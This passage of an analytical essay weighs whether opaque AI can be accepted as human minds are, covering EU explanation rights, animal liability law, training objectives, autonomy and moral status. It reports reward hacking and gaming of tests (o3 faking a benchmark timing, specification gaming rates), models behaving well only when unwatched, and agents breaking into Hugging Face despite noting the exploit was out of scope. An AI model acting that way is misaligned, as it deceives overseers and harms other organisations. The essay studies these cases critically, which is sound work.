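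European judges have been less willing to let the owner decide. A phone company had refused the Austrian customer a contract, and she wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit. An Austrian court ruled that the firm owed her an explanation, but the city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had told her enough. The firm said its method was a trade secret.

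In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company in this position must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation and decides how much she may see. Austrian law had provided that trade secrets generally win, and the court ruled that national law can't do this. The decision about what to reveal is therefore made by somebody with no stake in it instead of by the owner, much as Mitchell, and Cofone and Strandburg, recommend.

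The two courts don't contradict each other, because one applied law on fair sentencing and the other applied law on personal data. Even so, someone refused a phone contract in Vienna has a better claim to an explanation than a man sentenced to prison in Wisconsin had. But the European procedure works best when the obstacle is secrecy. If the disputed method is a large neural network, the authority will receive weights that the company's own engineers can't interpret.

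Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to ask for an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a "high-risk" AI system, such as one used in hiring, lending or policing, and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. This is less than an explanation of how the system works, and the organisation may know little about the system it used.

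The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date Article 86 would start to apply. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, until as late as December 2027 for most of the uses that Article 86 covers. The proposal didn't mention Article 86, but it would also delay the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, and the right in Article 86 is of little use until those rules apply.

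### Horses on the road

Animals would have given Pichai a better precedent than people for releasing something that is both owned and unexplained. Nobody can fully explain what happens in a dog's brain before it bites, yet millions of people own dogs and walk them near children.

The law deals with this largely by making somebody pay. One night in 1996, three horses bolted from a field in Devon, England, and ran onto a main road, where one hit a car and badly injured the driver, Hossein Mirvahedy. Nobody ever found out what had terrified the horses. The trial judge found that the owners had fenced the field properly, but in 2003 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held by three votes to two that the owners had to compensate Mirvahedy anyway.

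The court decided the case under the Animals Act 1971. The keeper of an animal from a dangerous species, such as the tiger, is liable for any damage it does, however careful the keeper was. For other species, the keeper is liable if the harm was likely, or likely to be severe, and came from a characteristic that the keeper knew about. The characteristic must be unusual in the species or one that its members show only at particular times or in particular circumstances. Horses don't normally crash through fences, but they may do so when badly frightened, and the owners knew that. The keeper is usually whoever owns or possesses the animal.

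Mirvahedy did not have to show what had gone on in the horse's head, and the owners couldn't avoid liability by saying that they didn't know. Other countries have similar rules. In France an animal's owner or user is liable even if the animal had escaped, and in California a dog's owner is generally liable for a bite even if the dog had never bitten anyone before.

A legislature could treat AI the same way, making owners pay for certain kinds of harm without waiting for interpretability researchers to explain the models. The people who profit from a system and can restrain it would then bear the cost of not understanding it. The animal rules also depend on how much damage a creature can do, not on how well anyone understands it. We understand a tiger's brain about as well as a cat's, but in Britain a private owner needs a licence and insurance to keep a tiger. By that standard, the owner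 of an AI system that can break into other companies' computers might also need a licence and insurance.

However, the rule for ordinary animals would work badly for AI. It relies on keepers knowing what horses are like, which people have had thousands of years to learn. Nobody has comparable experience with a model released last month. If owners were liable only for characteristics they knew about, they would also have a reason not to look for any, and the neglect that Mitchell complained of would become a legal defence. The rule for tigers avoids this problem because the keeper is liable whether or not they knew about the characteristic.

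Liability also works only if the victim knows about the harm. Someone bitten by a dog knows it, but Steve may never learn that his postcode made a difference, and Loomis couldn't tell whether the software had treated him unfairly. People in their position need an explanation before they can make a claim, so keeper liability can't replace the rights that the European court enforced.

The keeper of an AI system is also harder to identify. A breeder doesn't keep changing a dog's temperament after selling it, but a developer may update a model long after a bank has started using it. The EU's new product liability directive, for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, deals with some of this. It counts software, including AI, as a product, and a manufacturer can remain liable for changes that it controls after the sale. A court can presume a defect if the technology is so complex that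 the victim would find it excessively hard to prove one, provided the victim shows that a defect is likely. It can also presume a defect if the company fails to hand over evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose. However, the directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, not refused loans.

### What ownership doesn't settle

Ownership helps to settle who is responsible for the damage an AI system causes, and it decides who may look inside the system, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone who looks will find an explanation. Buying a horse doesn't make it easier to understand either. Google's control of PaLM's training data made it possible to count the Bengali translations in it, but didn't reveal how PaLM translates.

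Defenders of Pichai's comparison can add that people often answer for minds they don't own. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court held the supermarket chain Morrisons liable for the actions of a petrol station attendant it employed, who had abused a customer, followed him to his car and beaten him up, unprovoked. Morrisons couldn't explain the attack and had not wanted it. The law can therefore hold companies responsible for people whose actions they can't explain, as well as for property they can't explain, so Bender's contrast between the two is less sharp than it first seems.

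The attendant, however, could be prosecuted himself. Whether an AI system could ever bear any of the blame depends on what kind of autonomy it has. A court could also summon the attendant and question him without Morrisons' permission. When a model causes harm, its owner may control who can question it, and may have replaced it with a newer version by the time anyone tries.

Openly released models are a better reply to the complaint about secrecy. Anyone can download the weights of models such as Llama and Qwen, so their developers can't prevent outsiders from examining them. Much of the recent research on the meaning of individual neurons used these models. Secrecy therefore comes from how some companies sell AI, not from AI itself, and a critic who objects only to secrecy has no objection to open models.

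But developers who publish their weights often keep the training data to themselves. If Google had released only PaLM's weights, outsiders still couldn't have counted the translations in its training data. Mitchell also warns that companies that say they are open about their training data may mean only the small set used to adapt a finished model to a particular task, not the vast collection it learned most from. Open release also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible, because a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

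If a company published a model's weights, training data and test results, complexity would be the main remaining reason people couldn't explain the model, and the comparison with the brain would at least be relevant. Google had not released the weights or training data of the chatbot Pichai was defending.

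## Does it matter that developers set an AI system's objectives?

A company knows what it trained its model to do, even if it publishes nothing about the model. Google chose to train PaLM to complete sentences, for example, whereas nobody sets a person's goals in this way. Some critics think this makes AI easier to explain than a person. If an AI system pursues what its developers chose, we can trace its behaviour to their decisions, and they can disclose and defend those decisions even if nobody understands the network.

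Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that organisations can always account for the systems they use. An organisation that deploys a system has judged it fit for some purpose, so it can state that purpose, its assumptions and its grounds for thinking the system good enough. Kroll calls it malpractice to deploy an inadequate system and then make the excuse that nobody can understand it. Kroll accepts part of Pichai's comparison, writing that we may often not need to know a system's precise mechanisms, "just as we do not understand how humans make decisions", but takes this as a reason to question the people who chose the system.

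### Where developers' choices enter

The training data mostly explain what a model knows and can do. A commenter on the online post *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* predicted that every language model that plays chess well has a lot of chess in its data. Data can also change a model's manner in ways nobody planned. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a model that researchers trained to call birds by their nineteenth-century names. It began to answer like a person of that century on other subjects too, such as the role of women.

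Sometimes the influence of the training data becomes clear only after somebody looks inside the model. Language models used to answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. The research lab Transluce found that comparing the two numbers activated parts of a small model associated with dates and Bible verses, where 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those parts, the model answered correctly, according to If Anyone Builds It.

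The prediction objective explains some mistakes that would be baffling in a person. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, reasoned that a system trained to predict internet text would do better when the right answer was a likely piece of text, even on tasks where that shouldn't matter. They tested GPT-4 on a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It decoded 51 per cent of sentences correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13 per cent when it was unlikely. GPT-4 could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when asked to multiply it by 7/5 and add 31. Newer models may not make these mistakes, but McCoy and colleagues had predicted the pattern from the objective, without looking inside the network.

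Nearly all language models start with the same prediction objective, though, so that objective can't explain how they differ. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber point out in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) that a thing's purpose can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its makers started selling it as one and adjusted it for children. Developers likewise take a text predictor and train it further to give advice or answer questions.

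In this later training, people or other programs rate the model's answers, and those ratings can explain habits that nobody wanted. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in late 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 per cent, and it kept rising with later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, which accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI had created a reward to encourage the personality's playful style. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets the company checked, this reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same problems. The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused the model's answers as training data.

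Some developers train models to follow a list of principles, called a constitution. Outsiders can use it to see what the developer was aiming for, and so distinguish a policy from a fault. If a model refuses to discuss a medicine, for example, a principle about medical advice would show that the developer intended the refusal. But models often fail to act on values they endorse, and a principle can't explain behavior that departs from it.

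The remaining choices come at deployment, when a company gives the finished model written instructions. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI discovered the cause of the goblins, so the company instructed the model, in its coding tool, not to mention them. Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* reported that people could read this instruction because OpenAI publishes the tool's code, and that the company explained the habit later that week. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) adds that an account of a deployed system should cover its tools as well as its training. A model that could consult genetics databases scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without such tools scored no more than 0.44.

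Employers instruct people too, and a call-centre script explains what an employee says much as these instructions explain what a chatbot says.

### Designing the principle of evolution

The critics' argument assumes that a trained system ends up with the aims its makers chose. On *60 Minutes* in October 2023, Scott Pelley asked Geoffrey Hinton why people don't know how these systems work when people designed them. Hinton replied that people designed only the learning algorithm, which was "a bit like designing the principle of evolution" (CBS News, *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton*, 2023).

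The likeness to evolution is partly mathematical. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a simple learner that chooses among possible responses at random, but favours those with more weight:

probability of response i = wᵢ ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

When a response succeeds, its weight goes up, and the learner becomes more likely to choose it. Suppose two responses each have a weight of 1, and a success adds 1. After the first response succeeds once, its weight is 2, and the learner will choose it two times in three. The same arithmetic describes natural selection if the weights are instead the numbers of two kinds of animal, and success means having offspring.

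In both cases, only the success of the behaviour matters. If two different aims would lead to equally successful behaviour during training, the rewards can't favour the one the developer had in mind.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration used the video game CoinRun, in which a character starts on the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play the game. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. During training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level, and the network became good at reaching it. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the network generally ignored it and ran to the end.

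The network was still skilled at getting through the levels. But in every training level:

reward for reaching the coin = reward for reaching the right-hand end = 10

So the rewards did not favour one aim over the other, and Langosco and colleagues suggest that running right was easier to learn. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later test in which a trained network got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, only slightly more often than a program that simply kept moving or jumping to the right, which got it in 55.50 per cent.

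Even "run to the right" may be too simple a description of what the network learned. One part of the system chose the character's moves, and another estimated future reward. The estimates were highest when the character was at the wall. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the character ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The two parts had learned different things, so the system didn't have a single aim.

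Anyone who knew that the coin was always on the right could have predicted the problem, and it was easy to fix. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the network became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original experiment with the same result, and also found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to teach a network to find coins anywhere.

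However, records of the training don't always reveal what a system will learn. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a network to find a yellow line in a maze. When they then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. The training had never required it to choose between colour and shape, so somebody with a complete record of the objective and the training mazes could only have guessed which it would follow.

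### Cheating for a better score

The researchers rewarded the right thing in CoinRun, but often the reward itself is at fault. Infobae's *El lado oscuro del algoritmo* (2026) recounts an example that OpenAI researchers described in 2016. An AI agent was supposed to win a boat race but went round in circles collecting power-ups, because this earned it a higher score. Exploiting a flaw in the scoring like this is called reward hacking, or reward gaming. Here the training objective explains the behaviour very well, because the agent did exactly what its developers had rewarded.

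The boat-racing agent had no idea what a race was, but language models game their tasks even when they can say what the user wanted. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes an example in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Asked to write a fast program, OpenAI's o3 wrote code that found and returned the correct answer the scoring program had already worked out. The code also interfered with the timing so that it seemed to take almost no time. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered no every time.

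METR's tests didn't reward o3 for its scores, so METR takes the cheating as evidence of a habit that o3 had learned in training. How often o3 cheated varied widely between tasks. METR found cheating in only 0.7 per cent of runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run of one task from another set. On a further task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. METR had also paid people to get the best scores they could on its tasks, and knew of only one case in which a person cheated in this way. But people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late.

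There is good evidence that rewards in training encourage models to game their tasks. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models from before and after training that rewarded them for solving problems. In every pair, the later model gamed its tasks more often, by 32 to 170 per cent. One task was to summarise several texts, but one file was empty, and a model could pass the automatic check by inventing a summary of it. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to cheat.

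But the same reward can have very different wider effects. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reported on an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers let models cheat on programming tasks during training. Models strictly warned not to cheat later behaved much worse in other ways than models told that cheating was allowed. Both groups were rewarded for the same cheating, so the reward alone can't explain the difference.

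Researchers also can't reliably predict how far bad behavior learned in training will extend to other situations. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Claude on tasks they knew it could game. It became willing to do harmful things to satisfy a grader, but appeared well behaved in tests with no visible grader. Astral Codex Ten contrasts this with a 2025 experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code became malicious in general, and recommended theft to people who wanted to make money.

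Developers can keep reward gaming rare. On 1 December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public comparison of models. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed its tasks 0.8 per cent of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gamed them 4.1 per cent of the time. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8 per cent of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Someone who knew only that a company had rewarded its model for completing tasks couldn't have predicted how often the model would game them.

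### Evolution, parents and dog breeders

People have something like a training objective too. Evolution favoured whatever left more descendants, but people mostly care about other things, such as food and love, as Langosco and colleagues point out. Many people use contraception. Knowing what evolution favoured still explains some broad tendencies. McCoy and colleagues give the example of Clark's nutcracker, a bird that stores thousands of seeds a year and has a better spatial memory than the scrub jay, which relies much less on stored seeds. Our taste for fatty food made sense when such food was scarce. But none of this explains why a particular person turned down a job, so knowing a system's objective isn't enough to make the system explicable.

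Upbringing is more like AI training because somebody does it on purpose. Parents praise, scold and choose schools, hoping for certain results. But they control only a small part of what a child experiences, and they can't raise the same child again with one thing changed. Langosco and colleagues, by contrast, trained one network after another, moving the coin in a different share of the levels each time, and so learned what made the difference.

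We are often glad that people's aims differ from what rewarded them. An online post, *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, mentions wireheading, or stimulating the brain's reward system directly. People don't expect to find this rewarding, although it would be. Most parents want their children to care about their friends, not just about the pleasure friendship brings. Similarly, developers who know their rewards are flawed hope for a model that does its tasks properly even if cheating would have scored higher.

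Domestic animals come somewhere between people and AI systems. A sheepdog breeder chooses which dogs have puppies but doesn't design their brains. The breeder's purpose explains a good deal, such as why a border collie in a city may crouch and stare at passing bicycles, though selecting for herding produced a broader tendency than breeders intended. AI developers similarly have much more control than Hinton's comparison with evolution suggests, since they decide what to reward and can examine the results as they go. But they can still get behaviour they never asked for.

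Animal trainers face the same problem within one animal's lifetime. Infobae, following MIT Technology Review, compares the rewards in AI training to a dog's treats. A dog may learn to sit only when it can see the treat, much as Qi and colleagues' model misbehaved when it could see that someone would grade it.

In the discussion of *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, one commenter grouped trained AI models with plant varieties and most medicines because their makers can't easily explain their behavior. Others replied that people have bred plants for thousands of years, and that a new plant won't resist control in ways plants never have. Breeders' purposes also change slowly, while AI systems' goals vary widely, which is one reason Hill trusts AI systems less than people.

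### What a published objective would tell us

Suppose the bank that refused Steve a loan had trained its model to predict who would repay. If the bank published this objective, people could object that it ignores the harm of refusing a reliable borrower. A proposal that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises would have organisations publish a system's goals, the trade-offs they made and how well the system achieves those goals in use. A loan officer's aims are harder to determine, and nobody else chose them.

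But neither Steve nor the bank could tell from the objective what the model had learned to look for. Kroll imagines a credit model that learns to favour people in good clothes because they tend to have higher incomes. Like the network that ran to the right, it would do well until clothes were a poor guide to income, as when a careful saver applied in an old coat. Kroll rightly says that a proper review should reject such a model, but the reviewers would first have to discover that it relied on clothes, which they couldn't learn from the objective.

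Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automatic Decision Tools*, argues that the people who set an organisation's goals, those who develop its criteria and those who apply them to particular cases depend on one another's explanations, and that inscrutable tools can disrupt this exchange. A manager who wants to lend to reliable borrowers can ask a loan officer how they judge reliability. The officer's answer may be partly wrong, but a credit model that produces only a score gives the manager no explanation to question.

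A known training objective therefore helps most with explaining how a system came to behave as it does. Developers can check what they rewarded and what data they used, and sometimes retrain a model with one thing changed, which nobody can do with a person. Even so, when Anthropic investigated serious incidents involving its models in 2026, it couldn't identify a single root cause. Knowing the objective helps less with predicting what a system will do in a new situation, because it only narrows the system's possible aims to those that would have earned high scores in training.

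The gap between the objective developers set and what the model learned partly supports Pichai's comparison, since it means that nobody simply wrote an AI system's aims either. But it is also a reason to demand more explanation, in particular evidence about the finished model as well as about the company's intentions. If training reliably installed the objective, we could learn what a model was trying to do from a company's statement that it had trained the model to be helpful. As things are, we learn only what the company rewarded.

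The gap doesn't excuse developers, because they know about it before they start. A bank can test its credit model on applicants whose clothes don't match their incomes, and reject it if the clothes affect the results.

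## Does it matter whether an AI system is autonomous?

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were clearly autonomous in the sense that they chose their own route and nobody approved the steps. It is much less clear that they were autonomous in the sense that would let us blame them.

Operational autonomy means acting for long stretches without supervision. Moral autonomy means governing oneself by reasons and being answerable for what one does. A burglar has both, while a robot vacuum cleaner has only a little operational autonomy. Müller (2020) draws much the same distinction in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. The less a system depends on human control, the more operational autonomy it has. Responsibility requires moral autonomy, so a system can work alone for days without being responsible for anything.

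### How much AI can do alone

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported METR's latest measurements of "time horizons" in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure had been about an hour in March 2025 and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

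To calculate a horizon, METR estimates how long an expert needs for each task and then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve can be written as:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

Here t is the expert's time, h is the horizon and k sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If k were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete 75 per cent of nine-hour tasks and 25 per cent of 81-hour tasks. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes an expert, not by how long the model runs, so a model may finish a 27-hour task much faster than a person would.

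The trend is more certain than the number of hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so the 27-hour figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

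OpenAI has found a similar trend in its own work. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 per cent. People remained central to the research. The agents were far better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that runs finished models.

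Models do worse where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Neither result measures moral autonomy. Many people are bad at philosophy but are still responsible for what they do, and a model that scored arguments perfectly might not act on the good ones. OpenAI's o3, for example, cheated on a task even though it could tell that the user wouldn't want it to.

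### Answering for a mistake

Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the prescribed dose. Without looking inside the nurse's brain, the hospital can ask what happened, the patient's family can blame the nurse, and a regulator can suspend the nurse's licence. The nurse knew this beforehand and so had a reason to check the dose. A good nurse would also have checked for the patient's sake, and will take more care in future because of what happened to the patient.

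Suppose an AI system orders the same overdose. The family can question it and will probably get a fluent apology, but the system has no licence or savings to lose and may keep no record of the conversation. Its developer can retrain it or switch it off, which may prevent another overdose, but this is like repairing a faulty pump and doesn't hold the system responsible. Somebody else therefore has to answer for the system, and will struggle to do so without knowing why it ordered that dose. On this argument, we can accept not seeing inside people because they can answer for their actions, but if a system can't, its makers owe us an explanation of why it acted as it did.

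A defender of AI could reply that language models already do much of what answering involves. Müller cites James Moor's definition of a "full ethical agent" as one that can make explicit ethical judgements and can generally justify them reasonably. Moor's example is an average adult, but today's chatbots can produce such judgements and justifications on request. However, they lack the dependable tendency that Peters stressed in people to live up to the reasons they give.

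Müller says that people usually tie responsibility to being a person, and being a person to free will and consciousness. Those requirements may be too strict, since courts fine companies, which aren't conscious. A legislature could likewise make AI systems liable in their own name. But a fine works on a company because the people who run it care about the money. Unless an AI system cared about its money in a similar way, fining it would only be a roundabout way of charging whoever had supplied the money.

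Personal answerability can't be the only thing that makes opaque human decisions acceptable, though. Jurors in English criminal trials give no reasons for their verdict, must keep their deliberations secret, and can't be punished for reaching the wrong conclusion, yet we let them send people to prison. The judge's directions, the number of jurors and the possibility of appeal partly make up for the jurors' lack of answerability. An AI system could have similar safeguards, but somebody would have to build them and answer for whether they worked.

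It isn't always obvious who that somebody is. Müller describes a worry that autonomous weapons create a "responsibility gap", where neither the machine nor any person may be responsible for a killing because the commander didn't choose the target and the programmer couldn't foresee it. Müller replies that we don't assume someone is responsible for every event, and that the real issue may be how to distribute the risk. We already divide responsibility for a car among its maker, its driver, the mechanic and the authority that maintains the road. This works because investigators can usually tell whether the brakes or the driver failed. With an AI agent, the developer may blame the customer's instructions while the customer blames the training, and nobody can tell who is right without an explanation of why the agent acted as it did.

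### Does talk of minds protect companies?

Some critics think companies avoid answering for their systems by describing them as minds. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) object to phrases such as "the model creates realistic video" because they present the software as the actor and leave out the people who built and use it. They recommend describing what people use a system to do. They also object to saying that a chatbot "told" someone something, since this suggests a speaker who could take responsibility for the words, when the output is text "that actually no one is accountable for". In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), of the American privacy group EPIC, argue that such language lets large technology companies control how regulation is discussed.

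The Hugging Face break-in illustrates their point. "OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers" and "OpenAI ran software that broke into another company's computers" describe the same event, but only the second names OpenAI as the one that acted. Bender similarly complained that Pichai's remark about the human mind drew attention away from Google's decision to release its chatbot.

However, calling something a mind doesn't excuse whoever is in charge of it. Employers answer for their staff, who have minds. Avoiding mental language can also hide things that a company should answer for. One of the agents recorded that the exploit was out of scope and used it anyway. It is hard to explain why this was alarming without saying that the agent registered a limit and ignored it, but "ignore" is one of the words Bender and Inie want to avoid.

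Not all technology executives want people to think of AI as a mind. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, calls AI systems "internally hollow" in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026). A company that sells AI as a hollow tool will find it hard to blame the AI for what it does. Bender and Inie are right to ask who built and used a system, but we can ask this whatever words we use to describe the system.

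### Do reasons require motives?

Whoever answers for a decision has to give reasons for it, and legal scholars disagree about whether a system without motives can do this. Slosser and Olsen think it can. In the journal *Internet Policy Review*, they defend a form of the equal opacity argument that they call the universal inscrutability argument. Sarid and Ben-Zvi had objected that this argument is about the wrong kind of explanation. A complete biochemical account of an official's brain would describe the state of that brain, but it couldn't justify refusing someone a permit. Administrative law requires motivating reasons, which are considerations that count in favour of a decision and that the official actually took into account. Sarid and Ben-Zvi say people aren't black boxes in this respect, because we can ask for their reasons and examine the answers.

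Slosser and Olsen agree about the biochemistry, but reply that an official's motives are also hidden in the black box of the mind, and may have nothing to do with the decision's legal justification. They would judge an AI system's explanations by something like a Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its answers from a person's.

Much of this dispute comes from using "motive" to mean either something a person wants, such as promotion or revenge, or a consideration that affected the decision. Slosser and Olsen are right that giving reasons doesn't require wanting anything. But Sarid and Ben-Zvi's definition of a motivating reason mentions only considerations, and a system that wanted nothing could still have those. For example, researchers could show that Texas had figured in Claude's calculation when it worked out that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin.

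So a lack of wants doesn't disqualify an AI system from giving reasons, but a mismatch between its stated reasons and what decided the case might. Courts in many countries can overturn a decision that an official made for an improper purpose, such as refusing a permit to punish a critic, even if a lawful reason was available. A Turing test wouldn't detect such a mismatch in an AI system, because invented reasons can sound just like real ones.

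### The right to keep one's mind closed

Even if brain scanners could show why a recruiter had rejected a candidate, most of us would object to employers scanning their recruiters every evening. The law already restricts much cruder methods. Since 1988, American federal law has barred most private employers from making staff take lie detector tests, partly because the tests are unreliable. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it.

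If people have a right to mental privacy, we may ask less transparency of them than of machines, even where we could get more. We may tolerate unexplained decisions from judges because examining their minds would wrong them, even if their reasons matter. Regardless of how well we understand brains, this undermines the equal opacity argument, which relies on our tolerance as a sign that unexplained decisions are acceptable.

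Müller lists several meanings of privacy, including the right to be let alone and control over information about oneself. As far as anyone can tell, a credit model has no interest in either, so a bank that examines the model does not wrong it. The bank itself may have a commercial interest in keeping the model secret. Customers have a stronger claim to privacy, because an agent's recorded reasoning may include what a customer told it about an illness. That is a good reason to limit who sees the records, but not to leave the model unexplained.

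Mental privacy has limits even for people. It protects a recruiter's private thoughts, but the employer can still demand reasons for a rejection and compare them with the recruiter's other decisions. When enough is at stake, people may also have to disclose something about their minds. Pilots, for example, have to answer questions about their mental health before they may fly. Mental privacy is therefore a reason to ask people for less access to their minds, but not to accept less justification for their decisions.

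### If AI systems had moral status

The privacy argument would be harder to make if AI systems had interests of their own. In October 2026, Anthropic banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, effective 12 November. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* reports that the ban covers only extreme cases with no discernible purpose, and exempts ordinary frustration, dark creative themes, and testing and research. Anthropic enforces it mainly by letting Claude end the conversation (Hindustan Times, *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?*, 2026). When the company first gave some models this ability in 2025, it said it was "highly uncertain" whether they had any moral status.

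In philosophy, a moral patient is a being whose treatment matters for its own sake, and a moral agent is a being with duties. Müller's example of a patient that isn't an agent is a simple animal that can feel pain but can't make justified choices. If Claude turned out to be a patient, that alone would not make it responsible for anything.

Researchers suppress parts of a model, plant thoughts in it and put it through the same unpleasant scenario thousands of times. If models could suffer, some of these experiments would need the kind of justification that experiments on mice need. But ethics committees that review mouse studies consider the animals' pain, not their privacy. A being seems to have a claim to mental privacy only if it cares who knows its thoughts. Even a model that could suffer might therefore not object to someone reading its activations, and Anthropic's exemption for research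 suggests that the company sees no conflict either.

A system with a claim to privacy but no moral autonomy would be a difficult case. We would have a reason not to look inside it, but we couldn't hold it answerable for its actions. Being able to hold people answerable makes it easier to accept that we can't see inside their minds. A small child is in roughly the same position as such a system, but an adult is usually in charge and the child can't do much damage.

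Suleyman thinks developers should not even raise the possibility of moral status with their models. In an essay, Suleyman states that AI systems are not conscious and objects to Claude's constitution describing Claude's moral status as uncertain. Suleyman argues that a model that believes it may have rights may be impossible to control. The Tribune's *Will have disastrous impact on humanity* (2026) quotes Suleyman asking how much more dangerous the Hugging Face agents would have been if they had thought their rights were under attack. By the same reasoning, a model that believes it may have rights might resist inspection.

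The flat denial goes further than the evidence, because scientists have no agreed test for consciousness. Suleyman argues more convincingly in Business Standard's *Microsoft AI chief says Claude training risks making AI harder to control* (2026) that Claude's remarks about its possible feelings can't count as independent evidence, because its training encourages them. A denial trained into a model wouldn't count either. Suleyman wants developers to keep such speculation out of training and publish it separately for public review, but models would still learn from what people have written about consciousness. If a model's own word can't settle the matter, researchers have to look for other evidence, including inside the model. Uncertainty about moral status is therefore a reason to inspect AI systems, at least by methods unlikely to hurt them.

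### Animals that act on their own

A well-trained guide dog will disobey a command to go forward if a car is coming. This is a valuable form of operational autonomy, since the dog overrules a person on its own judgement. But if the dog gets it wrong, nobody asks it to account for itself. Medieval European courts did sometimes put animals on trial, and one in Falaise, Normandy, had a sow hanged in 1386 for killing a child. Today, authorities have dangerous dogs put down to protect the public rather than to punish the dogs, and the keeper is legally responsible for any compensation.

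People rely on animals that can't explain themselves or answer for what they do, but only within tight limits. A guide dog works within reach of a person, does one job, and can injure only people nearby. An AI agent may act on many computers at once before anyone looks at its work. Unlike a dog, an AI system can also apologise and promise to do better, which may lead people to treat it as answerable when it isn't.

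### Why more autonomy calls for more explanation

We usually ask people to explain less when they work more autonomously. A manager might check an intern's work line by line but leave a senior engineer alone for a week. Someone might conclude that we should also ask AI agents to explain less as they become able to work on their own for longer.

But the engineer earned that freedom through years of work they were accountable for, and they would be accountable for that week too. AI agents have gained operational autonomy in less than two years without gaining moral autonomy. Supervision also gets weaker as tasks get longer. If a person has to approve every action, they can stop a bad one without knowing why the agent proposed it, but they can't do this if they see only the finished work.

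Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to do something harmful. If the chance of a serious violation at each step is p, and the steps are independent, then:

chance of at least one violation in n steps = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent had a 0.1 per cent chance of a violation at each step, and the steps were independent, the chance of at least one violation would be about 1 per cent over ten steps and 63 per cent over a thousand. Real steps aren't independent, because an agent that has decided to cheat may cheat repeatedly. This makes it more important to know what leads to that decision, because knowing could let someone prevent a whole series of violations.

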